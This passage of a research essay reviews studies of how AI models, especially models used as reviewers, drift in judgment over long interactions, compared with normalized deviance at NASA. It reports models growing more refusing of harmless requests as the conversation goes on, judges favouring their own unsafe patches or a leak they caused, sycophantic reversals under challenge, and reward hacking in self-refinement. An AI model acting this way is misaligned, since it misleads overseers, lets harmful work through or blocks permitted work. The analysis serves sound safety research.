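In at least one experiment, models became stricter as the conversation went on. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 scenarios, each followed by 20 requests that sound alarming but are harmless in context, so an ideal model would comply with all of them. In one scenario, a user learning German wants sentences translated, the first of which is a question about how to buy weapons on the dark web.

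All four models complied less as the conversations went on. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70 percent of the first five requests but averaged 56 percent over all 20, which implies about 51 percent for the last 15. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL fell from just under 40 percent to 27 percent.

The design probably explains much of this. The models received the scenario only at the first turn. After that, they received the new request and up to four of their own recent replies, so by turn 6 the first reply was gone too. Without the scenario, a request for help with German homework looks like a question about buying weapons. Yuan and colleagues also suggest that early replies strayed from what the scenario called for and made later ones stray further. Either way, the experiment shows that losing information can make models refuse more, not that long conversations make them cautious.

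### Direction and the second test

Drift can make a model more permissive, if it loses track of a prohibition, or stricter, if it loses track of the reason a request is harmless. When recent messages cause the drift, its direction depends on those messages, as it did when ordinary questions brought Qwen back from its role as a broker. Drift can also be an improvement. In Menon and colleagues' emergency room scenario, the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, so an agent that began treating the sickest first would count as drifting. Normalized deviance, by contrast, moves in one direction, because each accepted departure makes a larger one easier to accept.

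The second test is whether the standard itself changes. Dongre and colleagues draw a similar distinction between context drift, in which a model loses or garbles information, and alignment drift, in which it departs from its intended behavior or values. Most of the evidence on fading instructions fits context drift. If restating the goal brings a model back toward it, the model had probably lost track of the goal rather than adopted a new one. At NASA, by contrast, the original design requirement was on file the whole time, and Boisjoly's written reminder did not restore it.

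Reminders are imperfect evidence, though. Ding and colleagues found that one short exchange restating the model's role restored its usual manner, but control exchanges without that content suggested that much of the effect came from the interruption. A reminder can also change a model's behavior while leaving a shifted standard in place, much as an order from headquarters would have grounded the shuttle without changing anyone's opinion of the O-rings.

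Movement along the Assistant Axis is more than forgetting, since a model that has taken on another character may judge the same request differently even with all the information in its context. But this shift depends mostly on the latest message, so it lacks the persistence that normalized deviance requires. The inherited portfolios are the strongest candidate for a changed standard. Several models acted on the record of what an earlier agent had done, even though the goal was still in the context. For the models that could still name the right goal, this is closer to failing to act on a rule than to understanding it differently.

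A simple check would distinguish between most of these possibilities for the reviewer. Partway through the week, someone could ask it to state the rule on untested changes and then apply that rule to the payment change. If the reviewer cannot state the rule, it has lost information, and repeating the rule with every request should help. If it states the rule correctly but still finds that the payment change complies, its earlier verdicts are the most likely cause.

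## How a reviewer's earlier verdicts affect its later ones

The models in the last three sections mostly answered requests or carried out tasks. Companies also use models as reviewers, to score answers, filter content and approve code. A reviewer can see its earlier verdicts again as a score on resubmitted work, in a file of similar cases, or earlier in the same conversation. The third test measures whether seeing them changes its later verdicts.

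### A failing score on the same work

Anchoring is the tendency for a later judgement to be drawn towards an earlier number or verdict. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 typically guessed 25 percent, while those who saw it stop at 65 typically guessed 45 percent.

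*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing an earlier score shifts the score an AI reviewer gives. The researchers prepared 20 fixed texts of decent quality, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight models scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version, a model saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also read that the text was a revision, which attempt this was, and what the previous attempt had scored. That earlier score was a random number below the pass mark and carried no information about the text, but the researchers didn't tell the model this. A third version mentioned only the revision. With repetitions, the study attempted 192,000 evaluations across the three versions.

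| Model | Change in score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Every model except Llama 3.1 8B scored texts reliably lower after seeing a failing score, though the difference for Llama 3.3 70B was tiny. The two increases in acceptance are within the margin of error. Gemma lowered its scores by only 0.07, but its acceptance rate fell by 6 percentage points because many texts were close to the pass mark.

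The effect was weakest in code review, averaging −0.05 points, compared with about −0.3 in each of the other categories. This is mildly reassuring for software review, but the result is based on five pieces of code.

All the earlier scores were failing, so the reviewers became harsher. Kapetanovic and colleagues left out passing scores because, in the workflow they had in mind, accepted work doesn't come back for review. At NASA it came back before every launch, and accepted software comes back whenever somebody wants to change it. A passing score might raise later scores as much as a failing one lowers them, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

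It is unclear whether the earlier score itself influenced the later one. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's probability of giving a 5 fell from 93 percent to almost zero when it was shown the earlier attempt's details, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Being told that the text had failed may have been enough to cause the drop. On a summarization task, however, the same model's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, as anchoring would predict. The details also included the attempt number, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the score.

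### Old mistakes that survive a second look

Kapetanovic and colleagues then used 441 real cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. Human reviewers had sorted each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. GPT-4.1 rejudged the 222 cases that an older model had got wrong. It corrected 48 when it saw no earlier verdict and only 25 when it saw the older model's wrong one. Seeing the wrong verdict therefore reduced the number of corrections by 48 percent.

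The older model had got the other 219 cases right. For these, the researchers made up a wrong earlier verdict, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76 to 68 percent. It switched to the made-up verdict in 17 of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without one. Every case in this group was drifting or prohibited, so some of the made-up verdicts were presumably "compliant," which would make them false approvals. The paper doesn't report any false approvals separately, although they would be the closest thing in the paper to normalized deviance.

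Telling the model to ignore the earlier verdict worked in some tests but not in others. On one summarization task, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points without extra instructions, by 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, and by 0.63 with instructions to reason step by step. In the 219 messaging cases, the warning removed the drop in accuracy, while step-by-step reasoning made no clear difference. In the 222 cases with real mistakes, both instructions led to more corrections overall, but seeing a wrong verdict still prevented 24 percent of corrections with the warning and 39 percent with step-by-step reasoning.

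These results meet part of the third test. The texts stayed the same and the researchers chose the earlier scores at random, so the added details must have caused the change. But nearly all the evidence concerns a second verdict on the same work, whereas in normalized deviance, accepting one case affects the judgement of the next, slightly worse one.

### When the reviewer did the work itself

An earlier commitment could also influence a reviewer that is judging its own work. Freedman and Fraser explained the foot-in-the-door effect by what people had already agreed to, and something similar might happen to a model that has just written code and must now judge its quality.

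*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) studied ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the baseline condition, the user presented an action for the model to rate in a fresh context. In the self-attributed conditions, the action appeared as the model's own output, either in an earlier turn or in the same reply as the rating. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the self-attributed conditions than in the baseline.

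In one experiment, GPT-5 rated patches (proposed changes to software) that it had written, and automatic tests established which ones worked. The researchers measured how well its ratings separated working patches from failing ones using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch appeared in an earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for patches that failed.

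The consequences were larger for unsafe code. In one setting, comments planted in the existing code had led models to write patches with security holes, and self-attribution made the models five times as likely to approve those patches. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just sent the documents itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. More room to reason did not consistently help.

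Merely telling a model that it had written a patch, or that another model had, usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as someone else's.

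The bias was usually small or absent when the work came from another model. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation made the patches look like its own. Exceptions included a set of computer-use scenarios in which the rating model had taken none of the actions.

The reviewer in the running example is mostly safe from this bias because the agent wrote the code. This would probably be true even if the two were copies of the same model, since GPT-5 judged its own patches very well when it saw them in a fresh context. The reviewer would be more at risk if it began helping to write the code. Suppose it rejects the login change on Wednesday and suggests a better version, which the agent submits on Thursday. The reviewer is now judging its own code in the same conversation where it wrote it.

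A past approval is also the reviewer's own output, so a reviewer might defend it as it defends a patch it wrote. Khullar and colleagues varied who seemed to have acted, but they did not test the effect of earlier verdicts or study long interactions, so their results don't bear directly on the third test.

### Reviewing again

If a conversation biases a reviewer, starting a new one should help. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model then looked for the errors in four settings.

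The results use a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that are real) with recall (the share of real errors that the reviewer reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Review | Errors reported per piece | Real errors found, out of 5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 4.5 | 1.4 | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 5.6 | 1.4 | 27.1% |
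| Fresh session, work and original instructions | 4.3 | 1.1 | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 1.1 | 21.7% |

A second review in the same session, with the first still visible, did clearly worse than a review in a fresh session. But a single review in the same session did about as well as the fresh one.

Song originally reported that the fresh session beat all the alternatives. While reusing the data, Song found that 92 percent of the error descriptions from one run of single same-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. Song could not confirm that they came from the model, so the corrected version leaves that run out. Without it, the fresh session no longer has a statistically significant lead over either a single same-session review or the fresh session that also had the original instructions.

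The remaining result has problems too. The fresh session did best in only one of the three runs, and in the last run it tied with the second same-session review. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, which could have helped or hurt either kind of review.

A follow-up experiment, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), compared one fresh review with several versions of a two-round review. The single review had an F1 of 0.376, and the two-round versions scored between 0.263 and 0.303. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because Song changed the method for matching reported errors to planted ones. When the reviewer could ask questions between rounds and read the author's answers, it found slightly more real errors (3.0 instead of 2.6), but its false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5.

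Song attributes this to pressure on a reviewer to find something new after reporting the obvious errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the worst version added a second review done without any knowledge of the first. The first round produced 5.2 false alarms and the second added about 4.5, for a total of 9.7. Combining two independent lists would give much the same result, since real errors tend to appear on both while false alarms differ. Repeated attempts caused the increase without any shared history, much as repeated requests can eventually get a forbidden answer.

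Neither experiment changed an earlier verdict, so neither meets the third test. But they show that a reviewer with more history or more rounds can get worse without becoming more lenient. Song's reviewers raised more false alarms, which would have made it harder for an agent to get their approval.

### Changing only the verdict

The experiment closest to the third test concerns refunds. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model received a written policy, a customer's request and three similar past cases with their recorded decisions. The researchers could change the recorded decisions without changing the facts, or the facts without changing the decisions.

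One customer requested a refund for a game on Steam, an online store. Steam guarantees a refund if the customer asks within 14 days of purchase and has played for less than two hours, and it reviews other requests individually. This customer had played for three hours before an update removed an advertised feature. The past cases were near-copies of this request, with a few details changed so that they deserved denial. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six tries when the record listed those cases as denied, and in all six when it listed them as approved.

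That example was unusually clear-cut. The table shows DeepSeek's average approval rates for 65 requests under nine policies that the researchers paraphrased from real ones. With no past cases, DeepSeek approved 55 percent of the requests.

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44% | 74% |
| Not shown | 33% | 59% |
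| Denied | 6% | 29% |

The rate was highest, at 74 percent, when the record showed approvals for cases that deserved denial, which is the combination that matters for normalized deviance. When the record showed the same cases as denied, the rate was 29 percent. Nothing else differed, so the recorded approvals caused the increase in later ones, as the third test requires. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern on these policies, and Claude Haiku 5.5 also followed recorded decisions on a set of invented policies.

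The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When shown past cases without their decisions, DeepSeek approved a new request less often if those cases deserved approval than if it saw no past cases. Past cases that deserved denial made no clear difference. Even when the past cases deserved approval and were shown as approved, it approved only 44 percent of new requests, fewer than with no past cases. People in Levari and colleagues' experiments also became stricter when bad cases became rare. Yao and colleagues used requests that three people had judged independently to check whether this strictness made the model more accurate. The effect was about as strong on requests that deserved approval as on those that deserved denial, so it did not simply correct the model's errors.

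Recorded denials also affected the model more than recorded approvals did. Among past cases that deserved denial, showing an approval raised the approval rate from 59 to 74 percent, while showing a denial lowered it to 29 percent. The other column shows the same asymmetry. If this holds elsewhere, keeping denials in a reviewer's record may protect it more than keeping approvals there endangers it.

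### How similar the earlier case has to be

The effect of recorded decisions depended heavily on how closely the past cases matched the new one. Changing the past decisions from denied to approved raised approval by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the new one, but by only 9 points in the same run when they were variants of a different request under the same policy. The effect of the facts was almost as large with the different request as with the near-copies.

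This suggests that small steps may matter in a way the jailbreak experiments couldn't establish. A reviewer that has approved an untested spelling correction has little precedent for approving an untested payment change, because the two have little in common. But if it approves untested changes to the menu, then the login page, then a minor billing screen, each new request closely resembles a recent approval. No one has tested such a sequence, and the dissimilar requests in this experiment also involved different rules.

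The requests were chosen to be close calls. DeepSeek had approved each of them in some trial runs and denied it in others, often because the policy left room for discretion. In such cases, fairness partly requires following precedent. Changing the decisions on past cases had no detectable effect on requests that DeepSeek always denied on its own, but those past cases were the less similar kind, and near-copies might have more effect. Luna decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way every time without seeing any past cases, yet near-copies changed its approval rate on those 45 by 27 points.

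Some of the written reasons fit the fourth test, which is whether the judge thinks it is following the rule. When DeepSeek approved the Steam refund, it cited similar past cases as evidence that the complaint was a valid ground under the policy's discretionary rule. If that reason is genuine, the model thought it was applying the policy, and the false approvals had become part of what it took the policy to mean.

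Wrong decisions in a record can therefore produce more wrong decisions. In another experiment, the researchers reversed a quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases. New decisions moved about 18 points toward the errors when the errors were random, and 40 points when they fell on the cases the search was most likely to return. Most of this shift disappeared when a model decided the past cases again before they were shown, but the improvement on the measure chosen in advance fell short of the researchers' target.

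### Whose verdicts they were

The past cases above greatly influenced DeepSeek's verdicts, even though they came from a database and DeepSeek had not decided them. Whether the cases came from the user, from a search tool or in the model's own turn made no clear difference. If reviewers behaved like people who want to be consistent, their own verdicts should influence them more than somebody else's. The evidence therefore favors the explanation that the record shifts what the reviewer treats as acceptable, in which case a new reviewer that inherits the record would also be susceptible.

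Yao and colleagues also had DeepSeek decide three clear-cut cases itself before a borderline one. It approved the borderline request 9 points less often after three approvals than after three denials, though that difference could easily be chance. The model's own verdicts may still have mattered, because the cases it approved deserved approval, so the verdicts and the facts should have had opposite effects. With less similar cases from the database, earlier approvals raised the approval rate by about 9 points, while earlier cases that deserved approval lowered it by about 18. Together, effects of that size would produce roughly the difference seen here.

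A much larger experiment on runs of verdicts, Temkit's *AMEL* (2026), is hard to use. Temkit gave 12 models between 5 and 50 earlier questions and answers of the same type, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, with answers that were mostly "yes," mostly "no" or evenly split. The model's most common answer changed in 15 percent of the combinations tested, and the changes were larger where the model had initially been unsure. Fifty earlier verdicts had about the same effect as five.

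Temkit concludes that a model becomes more likely to give whichever answer is most common in its history, but the scores do not support that. By the paper's own formula, models answered "no" about 11 percentage points less often after mostly negative histories and 10 points less often after balanced ones. They answered "yes" about 5 points more often after mostly positive histories. All three kinds of history made "yes" more likely, and the printed examples show models switching to "yes" after a run of refusals. If the scores are right, these models became more lenient after any run of verdicts, which would fail the third test because refusals had the same effect as approvals. This contradiction leaves the direction of the effect uncertain.

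Almost all the earlier verdicts in both of these conversation experiments were also correct, so later verdicts had almost no mistaken approvals to build on. A proper test would have a reviewer approve something it should have refused, and then show it something slightly worse.

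## Whether a reviewed agent can shift its reviewer's judgement

The reviewers in the last section saw scores, records and their own past verdicts, but the agents they judged never replied. In practice, an agent can explain a change, dispute a rejection and submit a new version. Its messages stay in the reviewer's context and can affect later verdicts too.

### Ten rounds of debate

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. In one task, two models from different developers argued opposite sides of an issue for ten rounds. The issues were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. After the debates, GPT-5 switched sides on 54.7 percent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9 percent. GPT-5 switched 72.7 percent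 of the time when the other model tried to persuade it with facts and data.

Reading had less effect. GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4 percent. In tests on two other models, hiding the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the change. Those models may have responded more to a text's general outlook than to its arguments.

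Geng and colleagues also tested what the models would do, for instance when acting as a city official who must decide whether a street performance without all its permits can go ahead. The two models changed their decisions about equally often after a debate, 40.6 percent of the time for GPT-5 and 40.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. In persuasion runs of two to ten rounds, stated beliefs mostly changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversations grew longer. An auditor who asked a reviewer about its principles after four rounds and again after ten might therefore hear the same answer, even if the reviewer's approvals had changed in between.

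Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the comparison has no control group of models that answered twice without debating. If a model picks one of two answers with probability p each time, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A model that gives its usual answer 85 percent of the time would therefore change its answer 25.5 percent of the time without any debate, slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did. This is more of a problem because the dilemmas had no obviously correct answer and the models already disagreed about the requests.

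But chance alone can't explain GPT-5's 72.7 percent, because independent answers to a two-way question differ at most half the time on average. Chance also wouldn't make actions change more often in longer conversations.

The figures also include changes in both directions, towards stricter and more lenient judgements. Geng and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the risky requests and was then more likely to convince the other model that the requests might be harmful. Some of GPT-5's changes may therefore have made it stricter.

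### Challenging a verdict

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, did include a control. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each judged which of two answers was better for 100 prompts, giving 200 verdicts. When the researchers neutrally asked the judges to reconsider, none of the 200 verdicts changed. When they argued for the other answer, 49 percent did, and the figure was 74 percent when the challenge cited experts who disagreed. (The researchers had set the models to always give their most likely output, so verdicts in ordinary use would probably be less steady.)

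Most reversals made the verdicts worse. Where people had recorded which answer they preferred, 64 percent of the reversals moved away from that preference. The judges reversed a larger share of the verdicts that people disagreed with (54 percent) than of those that people agreed with (45 percent). But 68 percent of the original verdicts matched people's preferences, so most of the verdicts they reversed were ones that people agreed with.

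In a second version of the experiment, the judges seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to which answer the challenge favored. This time, the challenge favored an answer chosen without regard to the verdict, so it sometimes supported what the judge had already decided. The judges reversed 19.4 percent of their verdicts, but they ended up with the favored answer only 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent after the neutral request. Slightly more than half of the reversals must therefore have moved away from the favored answer.

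An agent could not use such challenges to steer a judge toward a particular answer. But an agent whose submission was rejected only needs the judge to reverse its decision, since that means approving the submission.

After a first challenge that expressed doubt, 10.2 percent of verdicts differed from the original. That share rose to 39.0 percent after a second challenge that appealed to authority, then fell to 18.6 percent after a third that offered evidence. If the standard had shifted permanently, the share would not have fallen like this, so the reversals look more like giving in to pressure than like normalized deviance.

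### When a reviewer should change its mind

A reviewer that never changed its verdict would also be useless. If it rejects work for lacking tests and the agent points to tests it missed, it should approve. To distinguish a justified revision from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to against the evidence, researchers need to know whether the first verdict was right.

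Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, used multiple-choice questions, which have known answers. They took one model's answer and a different answer from another model. They then showed the first model the second answer, either as a user's reply or side by side with the first answer for it to judge. About half of the original answers were wrong, and in those cases the second answer was right. The table shows averages for eight models.

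| How the other answer appeared | Adopted when the first answer was wrong | Adopted when the first answer was right | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| User's reply, with full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 21 |
| User's reply asking "Are you sure?" and suggesting the answer | 65% | 43% | 22 |
| User's reply asserting the answer | 93% | 76% | 17 |

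The last column measures how well the models told good challenges from bad ones. The models changed the most answers when a user's reply made a bare assertion, but they were also worst at telling good challenges from bad in that case. They were best at it in the side-by-side comparison, where they also changed fewer answers, except for GPT-4o-mini, which changed its answers more often in that setting.

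An agent has much more reason to dispute a reviewer's rejections than its approvals. Suppose a reviewer rejects 100 changes, 90 of them correctly, and the agent argues against every rejection. If the averages for a user's reply with full reasoning held here, the reviewer would then approve about 41 of the 90 bad changes and about 7 of the 10 good ones. No one would dispute the bad changes it had initially approved. Even a reviewer that is fairly good at weighing arguments would become more lenient if it heard only arguments for approval.

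AI referees of scientific papers show the same weakness. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI referee received confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence. The referee then raised its scores for 81 percent of the papers and lowered none. Top papers gained as much as rejected ones, so the referee was not just correcting harsh first scores. *ReviewerToo* (2025) also found that AI reviewers performed worse after rebuttals, possibly because of sycophancy.

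Human referees seem better at telling strong replies from weak ones. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), a study of a large machine-learning conference, found that precise replies backed by evidence tended to go with higher scores, while vague or defensive ones had little effect. But authors who can supply evidence may also have written better papers.

### Many rounds with the same reviewer

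Most systems that use AI reviewers let the author try again after a rejection. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to translate mathematics into computer-checkable form, an AI reviewer examined 14 sections of a proof. It accepted three at the first attempt and all 14 within four rounds. *LLM-REVal* (2025) ran research papers through up to six rounds of AI review and revision. After one revision, average scores rose by 0.30 points for AI-written papers and 0.36 for human-written ones, and nearly all the papers were eventually accepted.

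Neither result shows that the reviewers relaxed their standards, because the authors had revised their work in response to the reviews. Also, when a process repeats until the reviewer accepts, acceptance doesn't show whether the work or the standard has changed.

The experiment in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating the two. One copy of a model edited college application essays over five rounds, and another copy scored each version and gave advice. People and a fresh copy of the judge also scored each version without seeing the earlier rounds. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge that had seen the earlier rounds gave higher and higher scores. Human scores fell toward the end, and the fresh judge's scores stayed close to them.

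The fresh judge makes this convincing because it was the same model as the author and the original judge, but it was not fooled. The history must therefore have contributed, even if the author and original judge shared blind spots as copies of one model, as Pan and colleagues suggest.

It's less clear how the reviewed agent shifts its reviewer's judgement. Scores became inflated when the author and judge could both see one previous round, and more so when both could see three. When one could see three rounds and the other only one, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scorers' was no longer statistically significant. If seeing earlier essays were enough to lower the judge's standard, a judge that saw three rounds should have inflated its scores whatever the author saw. The effect was also weaker in GPT-4, and both models tested are now very old. Nobody made the essays worse on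 purpose, so the experiment did not test gradual escalation.

People who review code from AI agents also become more lenient with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers of public software projects through 11,429 reviews. The approval rate for agents' code rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

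Yu and colleagues favor habituation over justified trust as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less, but better code would also need fewer comments. The agents were updated during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so the reviewers may have been right to trust the agents more. The accounting studies of long-tenure auditors have the same problem.

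### What memory carries into the next session

The fifth test is whether a looser standard continues after the exchange that produced it ends. A new session would normally start without the history, but many AI products now store notes from earlier conversations and insert them into new ones.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students. They asked five models for advice about personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The table shows how much the share of sycophantic replies changed when the models had added context.

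| Model | Full conversations (percentage points) | Stored profile of the user (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may have caused much of the increase. Conversations unrelated to the user also raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini, so not all of the effect comes from knowing the user.

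In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what such notes leave out. They wrote conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, stored them with three commercial memory systems, and then asked a model a related question. They measured how often a model that answered correctly without any context switched to the answer the user's mistake implied. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 percent of the time when it saw the full conversation and 41.2 percent when it saw notes from a system called Mem0. On science questions, the rates were 1.1 and 3.5 percent.

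The notes tended to preserve the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken belief (43.7 percent) or criticized it (42.1 percent). It fell to 6.9 percent when the user accepted the criticism and withdrew the claim. Replacing the notes with summaries of about the same length that covered both speakers reduced the rate from 41.0 to 12.8 percent, so the loss of the correction was a large part of the problem. Memory could also help when the user had been right, as the models then used the stored notes to correct most of their wrong answers on moral questions.

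A reviewer's notes could lose information in the same way. Suppose the test server is down on Tuesday, and the reviewer approves an untested menu change on condition that the agent runs the tests by Thursday. The reviewer stores the note "untested menu changes acceptable." Next week's session includes that note but no record of the outage or the condition, so a one-time exception looks like a general rule. NASA lost detail similarly when it cut eighteen pages of analysis on mission 51-C to a single chart. Nobody has to persuade the new reviewer, which may sincerely believe that it is applying the rule, as the fourth test requires.

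So far this is only a plausible route. The memory experiments stored users' opinions and traits, and a model that adapts its answers to please a user may not treat an old verdict as a precedent. In Vaid's experiments with teams of agents, cheating mostly did not carry over when a new agent received only notes. But Yao and colleagues' refund reviewers followed past decisions from a database about as readily as decisions in their own earlier turns.

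### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have had one reviewer judge one agent over many rounds of slowly worsening submissions, with a fresh reviewer judging the same work for comparison. *EPC* (2026) measures the opposite effect, how an agent adapts to its evaluator. *PromptOps* (2026) studies "judge drift," but uses the term for a judge that agrees less with people because the cases have changed, even if the judge has not.

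The experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers would write a few hundred code changes and have people rate how seriously each one breaks the rule on testing, from 0 (fully tested) to 10 (an untested change to the payment system). The reviewer would see about 30 of them, from least to most severe. At several points, the researchers would copy the conversation and give each copy one change from a fixed set covering the whole scale. The copies keep the measurements out of the reviewer's history, and the fixed set rules out the kind of drift that *PromptOps* describes.

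A fresh reviewer would judge the same set. The chance that a reviewer approves a change of severity s can be written as

chance of approval = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((s − θ) ÷ k))

Here θ is the severity at which the reviewer approves half the time, and k measures how inconsistent the reviewer's decisions are near that point. The next table uses invented numbers to show why both matter.

| Severity | Fresh reviewer (θ = 3, k = 0.5) | Looser standard (θ = 5, k = 0.5) | Less consistent (θ = 3, k = 2) |
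|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | >99% | 73% |
| 3 | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 2% | 50% | 27% |
| 7 | <0.1% | 2% | 12% |

A study that tested only changes of severity 5 would find more approvals in both of the last two columns. But the inconsistent reviewer, unlike the one with a looser standard, also rejects more good work. Only a rise in θ would be evidence for the second test.

Other versions of the history would show what caused the rise. One would replace the reviewer's approvals with refusals and leave the submissions unchanged. Another would present the same submissions and verdicts in random order. A third would contain 30 rounds of properly tested work, to measure the effect of a long and friendly relationship, and a fourth would attribute the earlier verdicts to another reviewer. The agent would submit its work without comment in some runs and argue for it in others, using arguments the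 researchers had already marked as sound or unsound.

| Test | Result that would count for normalized deviance | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge would refuse the same thing all at once | The fresh reviewer refuses serious changes that the long-term reviewer approves | Both approve them equally often |
| The standard moves | θ rises, and the reviewer correctly notes that tests are missing | Only k rises, or the reviewer overlooks the missing tests |
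| Earlier acceptances cause later ones | θ stays low when refusals replace the approvals | θ rises just as much after refusals |
| The judge does not regard itself as breaking the rule | Asked separately, the reviewer answers that the change complies | It answers that the change breaks the rule but approves it anyway |
| The new standard persists and spreads | θ stays high in a new session that has only the notes, and for other agents or rules | θ returns to normal in the new session |

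The random-order version tests whether gradual escalation has an effect beyond that of precedent. If random order raised θ as much as the steady climb did, precedent would matter but gradual escalation would add nothing.

The number of histories matters more than their length. The researchers would need about 200 separate histories for each version to reliably distinguish a 10 percent approval rate from a 20 percent one. Sampling one history 200 times would show only how consistent the reviewer is after that one history.

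Researchers should also run the experiment without editing the reviewer's own verdicts. Edited histories can show that approvals loosen a reviewer's standard, but a reviewer that refuses the first untested change, and every one after it, never accumulates those approvals. Such a reviewer could be quite susceptible to precedent and still be safe with an agent that starts from a clean record, at least until the reviewer inherits someone else's notes.

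## What a reviewer should be allowed to remember

If past approvals can loosen a reviewer's standard, the obvious remedy is to delete them. A small example shows why that isn't enough.

Suppose a company lets its agent switch off automated tests that get in the way, but allows no more than three to be off at once across the whole product. The agent switches off one more test at each of ten steps and never switches any back on. One reviewer compares each version with the last version it accepted. A second remembers nothing from earlier reviews and sees only the current change. A third counts all the tests that would be off after the change and compares the total with the limit of three.

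| Step | Compared with last accepted version | Current change only | Total compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 more test off: accept | 1 test off: accept | 1 test off: accept |
| 2 | 1 more: accept | 1: accept | 2: accept |
| 3 | 1 more: accept | 1: accept | 3: accept |
| 4 | 1 more: accept | 1: accept | 4: reject |
| 5 to 10 | 1 more each time: accept | 1 each time: accept | Still 4: reject |

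The first two reviewers let the agent switch off ten tests, and the third lets it switch off three. Only the first reviewer has a memory, but the first two make the same mistake because both measure the size of each step. If the agent took steps of three, they would let it switch off thirty. The first reviewer judges each step against precedent, as NASA did when it checked whether new damage was within the "experience base." The second has no precedents to follow, but it also doesn't know how many tests are already off.

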